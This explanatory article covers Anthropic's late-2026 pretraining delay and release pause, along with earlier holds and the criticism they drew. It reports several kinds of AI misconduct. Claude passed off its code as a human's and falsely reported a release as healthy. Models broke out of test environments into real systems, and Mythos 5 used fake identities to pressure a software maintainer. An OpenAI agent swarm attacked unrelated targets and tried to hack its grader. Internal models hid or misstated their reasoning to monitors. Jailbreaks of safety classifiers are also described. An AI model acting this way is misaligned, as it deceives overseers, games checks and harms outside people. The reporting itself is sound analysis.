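# Anthropic's six-week delay of its next Claude model and its pause on public releases (November 2026)

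## The stages between training a Claude model and releasing it

Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also disclosed a separate, open-ended pause on the general release of new frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of ability any developer has reached.

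Training and release are easy to confuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six-week delay to the public release. A good deal of work happens between the start of training and a public launch. A company can stop at several points during that work, and the point it chooses determines which dangers it holds off.

### Opus, Mythos and Fable

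Claude models have a family name and a number. Opus was once Anthropic's flagship line. In *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the education company DeepLearning.AI described Opus 5 as a workhorse for everyday use that is cheaper to run than Fable 5. Anthropic now recommends Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, as the starting point for most coding and office work.

Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, share the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and only authorised organisations may use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). When the safeguards don't affect a response, the two should perform almost alike. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos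 on one test of scientific research work.

Anthropic launched its newest pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026, three weeks before Amodei's essay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, found that they were still the latest on the company's list on December 1, alongside Opus 5.5 from September and Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, from October. The delayed model, which Amodei did not name, belongs to a later and more powerful generation.

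### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and training slightly adjusts its weights after each error. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the training data as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the rest.

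Pretraining produces a raw model that can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. Researchers judge it by its pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, where lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Training takes a vast amount of computing, though less than outsiders tend to assume. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article and a colleague's remarks.

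The dates for Opus 5 give a rough idea of how long the later stages take. Its knowledge runs to May 2026, and Anthropic launched it between the releases of Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September. So at most about four months separated the newest text in its training from its launch, and post-training and testing presumably took place in that time. These dates don't show when pretraining began, which may have been much earlier.

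Theft is the first risk, because the weights exist as files from the moment pretraining starts. A thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. In the June system card, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The company did not think such states were prioritizing this.

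A hold before pretraining removes that risk and every later one for the new model, because the model doesn't exist yet, but it also leaves nothing to test. Security work suits this kind of hold well because the defences have to be in place before the weights exist. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei giving the security of the weights as one of two main reasons for the delay. The other was alignment, the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend and keeps to the values that its training aimed at. The case for stopping so early is weaker for alignment. Researchers can repair known faults in the training material and try new methods on older or smaller models, but they can't find out whether the fixes carried over until the new model exists.

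Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic trains Claude toward a set of values written down in a document it calls a constitution.

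If the scoring at this stage has a flaw, training rewards the model for exploiting it. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models make these attempts, and evidence that defective ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

Post-training can add a lot of ability without any new pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a later model, o3, reached 149, again with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training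 on a single base model. SemiAnalysis adds that Anthropic gained significantly from larger pretraining, so stopping pretraining probably sets Anthropic back more than it would have set OpenAI back in those months.

Still, a developer can keep making progress while pretraining is on hold. It can put more effort into post-training the models it already has, or use the time to find better training methods for the next run. Kaplan raised both points against a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and he thought that the push towards reinforcement learning might bring greater alignment risks. The objections apply equally to Anthropic's own delay. Amodei admitted part of this in a footnote that Rojas quotes, saying that smaller-scale research continues inside the company and will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

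A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked more bluntly whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Kaplan's charts, published four days later, make that a fair question. They include three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reported that the November model shows a sharp drop in pretraining loss and an ability score well above that of Fable 5.2. Anthropic therefore had a stronger model than its public ones to work on around the time the delay began. The charts don't show whether the delay changed what the company did with that model.

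### Testing and use inside the company

Testing overlaps with training. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model saved at various points, and judges the model by the results for the release candidates and the trend across training. Some tests are automated. In uplift trials, researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Outside experts also try to get the model to behave harmfully. Anthropic runs most evaluations itself but also gives external testers different versions of the model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the new model affects the company's latest assessment of catastrophic risk.

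A hold at this stage lets Anthropic study the model itself, which an earlier hold could not, though how much it can learn is less certain. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always express it in words. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, another month of similar tests may produce the same misleading results. Testing can also be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, as Johnson recounted.

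Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, and it can begin long before public release. Anthropic's employees used Mythos 5 extensively before its launch. Unintended actions become a practical problem at this stage because the model is doing real work on the company's systems. The June system card includes some small examples. In one, Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. In another, it reported that a production release was healthy without checking properly.

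An unreliable employee might have the same faults. Anthropic worries more about a model that behaves this way and also has extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, because its actions could raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. In June the company judged that the risk of significant harm from its models' misaligned actions was very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model.

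Staff also use Claude to develop the next Claude. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid" recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given the uncertainties about alignment.

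Once a model exists, holding back its internal deployment is the most direct way to limit both dangers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while tests continued and staff strengthened the monitoring. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, frontier-advancing model for capabilities research, the work of making models more able. Both steps still allow some internal use. Preventing all use would have a drawback, because everyday work can expose faults that planned tests miss.

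### Restricted and general release

In a restricted release, selected customers get a model that the public does not. Anthropic has strictly limited distribution of Claude Mythos Preview in this way since early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The main channel was Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that defend critical software. They could use the model to look for weaknesses before potential attackers had anything similar. However, the model is now used outside the company, so safety depends on Anthropic having chosen its customers well and on those customers keeping control of their access.

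The public got a model of that class about two months later, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview, which never went on general release, so the two months measure the lag for a level of ability. By November, Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Restricted access now ran alongside public release, for customers who needed the abilities that Fable blocks.

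General release makes a model available to the public and to ordinary business customers, which exposes it to misuse by people nobody has vetted. Anthropic warns that people could use abilities like those of Fable 5.2 to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons. Its main defence is the misuse classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those that would help with serious harm. In most Claude applications, a flagged cybersecurity request goes to Opus 4.8 and a flagged biology request goes to Opus 5. General release also means that other AI developers and major governments use Claude in their work, and Anthropic noted in June that a misaligned model could undermine research or decisions there.

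When a model can launch depends partly on whether its classifiers are ready. To launch Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic prioritized robustness and broad coverage in its classifiers and left greater precision for later. It has since reworked the biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic began the current release pause because it found that its classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models require.

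This is the easiest hold to reverse, even after a launch. Customers send requests to servers and never receive the weights, so Anthropic can cut off access and later restore it, as it did with Fable 5 after a government directive in June. Nobody can recall stolen weights that way. But a hold before general release leaves the finished model inside the company, where its weights still need guarding and employees can keep using it, including for research on its successor, unless Anthropic restricts that use separately. If employees do so through a long release pause, the gap will widen between the models that shape Anthropic's work and those the public can examine.

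## Releases Anthropic held back or delayed from April to October 2026

Anthropic had also held back its first Claude model, which was much weaker than the models it held back in 2026. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the company delayed the model for roughly six months, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He said Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race.

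### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June

In its first hold of the year, Anthropic delayed wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours to review the model's alignment, which it had never done before. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable, and worried that it might damage the company's own systems. The model passed the review, and staff began using an early version on February 24. Anthropic later disclosed problems in its safety processes that it found after using the model internally.

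Testing then revealed a jump in hacking ability. The model could find flaws that a program's own developers didn't know about and work out how to exploit them, often with no human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes two flaws the model found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The other was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available, because the skills that help defenders would also help attackers.

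Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. The developer Simon Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, found the risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

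Anthropic made any wider release of Mythos conditional on better safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers. It first tried some of them on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. The April announcement set no date for a wider release and did not specify a test that the safeguards had to pass. Anthropic noted in Mythos's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. No rule required the hold, so Anthropic could end it at its own discretion.

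On May 28 Anthropic announced "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to release models of this class within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On June 9, nine weeks after the April announcement, it declared its safeguards robust enough and launched Fable 5. These statements are consistent if Anthropic finished the safeguards in that last week. But the launch post didn't explain what had changed since June 2, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

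### Whether Anthropic had the computing capacity

OpenAI instead told investors that Anthropic had held the model back because it lacked computing power. In Adepu's account, *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, the shortage affected both training the model and running it for customers. The claim about training can't be right, since Anthropic had already trained the model and dozens of organisations were using it. The claim about running it for customers is more plausible, though it came from a competitor with an interest in looking better supplied.

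Mythos Preview was expensive. Once partners had used up their credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Fable 5 was cheaper, at $10 and $50, but Anthropic still had to ration it. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until June 22, then charge subscribers extra until it had enough capacity to make the model a standard part of their plans. Price is a rough guide to running costs, but if capacity was that tight in June, a wide release of Mythos Preview in April would probably have been difficult.

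Anthropic answered with the safety case it had already made. Users had also complained that Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was moving computing power to Mythos. Axios reported that the company told them none of its changes were meant to redirect computing resources. That denial doesn't settle whether Anthropic could have served Mythos to everyone. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the restriction "largely" to the model's hacking skills, so there may have been other reasons.

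Still, if Anthropic had only been short of computing power, it could have charged a high price or kept a waiting list. It wouldn't have needed to limit its partners to security work or spend months improving classifiers. Both explanations are probably partly true. If so, the shortage reduced the revenue Anthropic gave up by being cautious, because it couldn't have sold all the access it was withholding.

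### Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and the user received a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity blocks.

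Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round all of a model's safeguards. They found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks entirely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. To help catch them, it began requiring that all traffic on these models be retained for 30 days, including business customers' data.

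Another safeguard would make Fable 5 give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this deep in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described a backlash that included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

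Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to tell users when it sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. But it kept the restriction, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, so Howard's objection remained unanswered.

The launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). A company preparing to sell shares has a commercial reason to sell its best model, but the timing alone doesn't show that this influenced the decision.

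### The withdrawal the government forced, June 12 to July 1

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all users the same day and kept its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

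Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. The government issued its order after learning of their report, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases.

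The warning is partly justified, because no developer can promise a model that can't be jailbroken. However, Anthropic had decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough, and no settled public procedure existed for checking or overruling that decision. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party only two days before the order.

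On June 26 the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed off, Fortune (2026) reported. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because officials trusted a short list of vetted users more than they trusted the classifiers.

The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had updated the safeguards and was expanding its work with the government on testing models before release. It had also started drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the company opened a programme for researchers to report new cybersecurity jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary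 Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

### Amodei's defence of the record in October

On October 21 Amodei included the Mythos hold in a list of nine decisions that he considered good for safety and costly for Anthropic. He was replying on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's conduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the other eight:

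- support for SB 53, California's AI safety law
- very strict biological safeguards
- Amodei's June essay on AI policy
- the company's clash with the US Department of War, which had wanted full access to Claude
- support for export controls
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- extensive safety reports and system cards
- a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

The headline of Constantin's *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (2026) puts the Mythos hold at four months. According to Constantin, Amodei wrote in his post that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June.

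Four months overstates the delay. Staff began using the model on February 24, which was 105 days, or about three and a half months, before June 9. That count includes the six weeks before the April announcement, and Anthropic would have spent some of that time testing any new model. After announcing the model, Anthropic declined to release it for 63 days, or about two months.

Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The sacrifice looks smaller given the shortage of computing power, since Anthropic probably couldn't have used the whole lead commercially. But two months was still a fair share of the lead, because the lead was short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By October it was already warning that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting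 software flaws.

Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions had cost Anthropic a good deal, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them, without specifying which. One of Calvin's criticisms, which Mowshowitz also lists, bears directly on the holds. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos partly supports him, because the policy didn't require it. But customers, rivals and officials had no written standard for judging whether June 9 was too early.

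### How the holds ended

Anthropic ended the Mythos hold when it judged its safeguards ready. It had evidence from outside testers but made the decision itself. After the June withdrawal, however, Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department before it could bring the models back.

After the Mythos hold ended, Anthropic continued to restrict the most dangerous skills to vetted users. Fable 5.1 went on general release on September 1, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted organisations. On October 6 Anthropic expanded its verification programme for security professionals into three tiers of access and announced that Glasswing members, the short list of partners from April, would move into one of them.

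If Anthropic follows the same pattern with the pause Amodei disclosed in November, it will resume releases based on its own assessment, starting with broad filters and narrowing them later.

Apart from the one-day review in February, Anthropic's staff could still use the models during its holds in this period, and none of the holds stopped training. OpenAI had gone further after a security incident with an internal research model, holding back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, cited that decision in a letter to Anthropic and asked whether the company would hold back comparable training runs or deployments.

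## Why pressure to slow down grew from July to November 2026

Anthropic's holds in the spring were mostly about how people might misuse a Claude model, but over the summer the company also had to account for Claude's own actions. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability.

### The summer's break-ins and the employees' letter

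The models were supposed to attack a simulation and were told it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found more tests with internet access. These included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and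 found nothing else as serious.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The model had created fake identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained a real software project into approving malicious code, according to a notice published with Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

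In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models. The first was motivated reasoning, which led the models in the four break-ins to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. The second was a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. A correctly configured test would have prevented the four break-ins but would not have fixed the models' faults, which Anthropic had described in earlier system cards. The British case involved no configuration mistake.

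Pressure also came from inside the industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter came out two days before Anthropic's disclosure, so public news of Claude's break-ins can't have prompted it.

### Amodei's September essay

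On September 12, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He wrote that studying their alignment risks then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but that researchers could learn plenty from current models. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

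Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He warned that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged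 every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

The two reasons depend on each other. A fault that does little harm in today's models could do enormous harm in stronger ones, so rapid progress is dangerous if alignment doesn't improve at the same rate. Amodei offered the 6 to 12 months as a worry rather than a calculation. His case for slowing down depends on models' abilities growing faster than researchers can fix their faults, not on the exact figure.

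Amodei then proposed a plan in three steps:

- Every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outside testers with access like an employee's, who would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training processes as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
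- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify that the other side was complying.

Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to the evaluators. The limits on progress depended on other companies and on governments. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training. He had called for a slowdown without promising that Anthropic would slow down alone, so the pretraining delay in November went further than anything the company had pledged in September.

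Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei was sincere but objected that all his proposals benefited Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Without that requirement, he expected evaluators at Anthropic either to earn similar salaries from the same funders or to earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there.

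Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. On the day the essay appeared, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and cited concerns about AI safety.

A week after the essay, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times ran the story as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). OpenAI had released Astra on September 3, and some potential investors were asking whether it would take business customers from Anthropic. On the expenses platform Ramp, Astra accounted for about 13% of companies' AI spending, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable.

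Anthropic declined to comment. One source told Reuters that the company was evaluating the model's safety as it deliberated. Releasing a finished model would not have broken any promise in the essay, which was about how fast companies improve their models. But Amodei had warned in it that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and his company was now reportedly weighing a launch for commercial reasons. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, though the sources had not named the model they meant.

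### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei published the essay. At the company's invitation, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks there, from August 12 to October 29, to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and, if so, how much of the speedup came from AI. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, performance data for released and unreleased models, and figures on computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

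On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those a computer can grade. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

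The figure is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. It said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It also cautioned that work with no clear right answer might not have sped up as much.

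METR guessed that AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power spent on training did not explain the change. It was much less sure of AI's share, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

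This broadly supports Amodei's first concern, although METR dated the acceleration to several months before the summer. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding progress back. METR was concerned that the acceleration could start to compound.

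The estimate was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down while his own company sped up. Anthropic did not immediately comment. The measurements covered a whole year, and only the last few weeks came after the September essay, so they can't show whether Anthropic changed course in response to its own argument.

Outsiders also have limited means of checking METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible and has some safety value, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it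 divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. That division matters a great deal because Anthropic promises to give safety time to catch up.

One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Even a declined offer fits Karpf's prediction about evaluators and jobs to some extent, but METR still published a conclusion that Anthropic had reason to find uncomfortable.

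Anthropic had its own early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI's boost to its research was large but short of a doubling. It was less certain in a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Yet the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

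METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in all these estimates. Anthropic's public wording was therefore firmer than the conclusion it had reached privately.

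### The safety community turns on Anthropic

Many AI safety researchers had once considered Anthropic an ally. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent ones had broken with the company by November, some arguing that it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, had resigned over safety concerns.

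On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. In a separate announcement, the center complained that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). It also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of dropping its commitments to pause on its own, which Anthropic had removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.

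The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Others included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face; the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By November 24 the number of signatories had passed 1,000, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

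Such a broad group could agree that Anthropic didn't deserve its reputation, but could hardly agree on what the company should do. The statement contains no demand for a pause or any other specific safety measure. It threatened Anthropic's standing with the people the company hoped to recruit and persuade, while the company was also seeking investors.

Amodei had answered some of these charges in his October defence of the company's record. In the September essay, he had acknowledged that the company's advocacy of regulation drew accusations of regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He has also repeatedly argued that a safety-focused company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry. Critics could answer this with METR's estimate, since a company that doubles its own pace also pushes its rivals to move faster.

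On November 19, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

Five days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that similar fears had spread among current employees of the two companies. More than two dozen sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. There was already some public evidence of this power, since an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

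The sources attributed part of the danger to reinforcement learning, because more capable models get better at cheating to raise their scores. Monitoring was also becoming harder. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. All the sources were anonymous, and Mills gave no breakdown between Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unclear from the story how many Anthropic employees held these views. But Anthropic's alignment lead had voiced concern publicly in September, writing on X that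 development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

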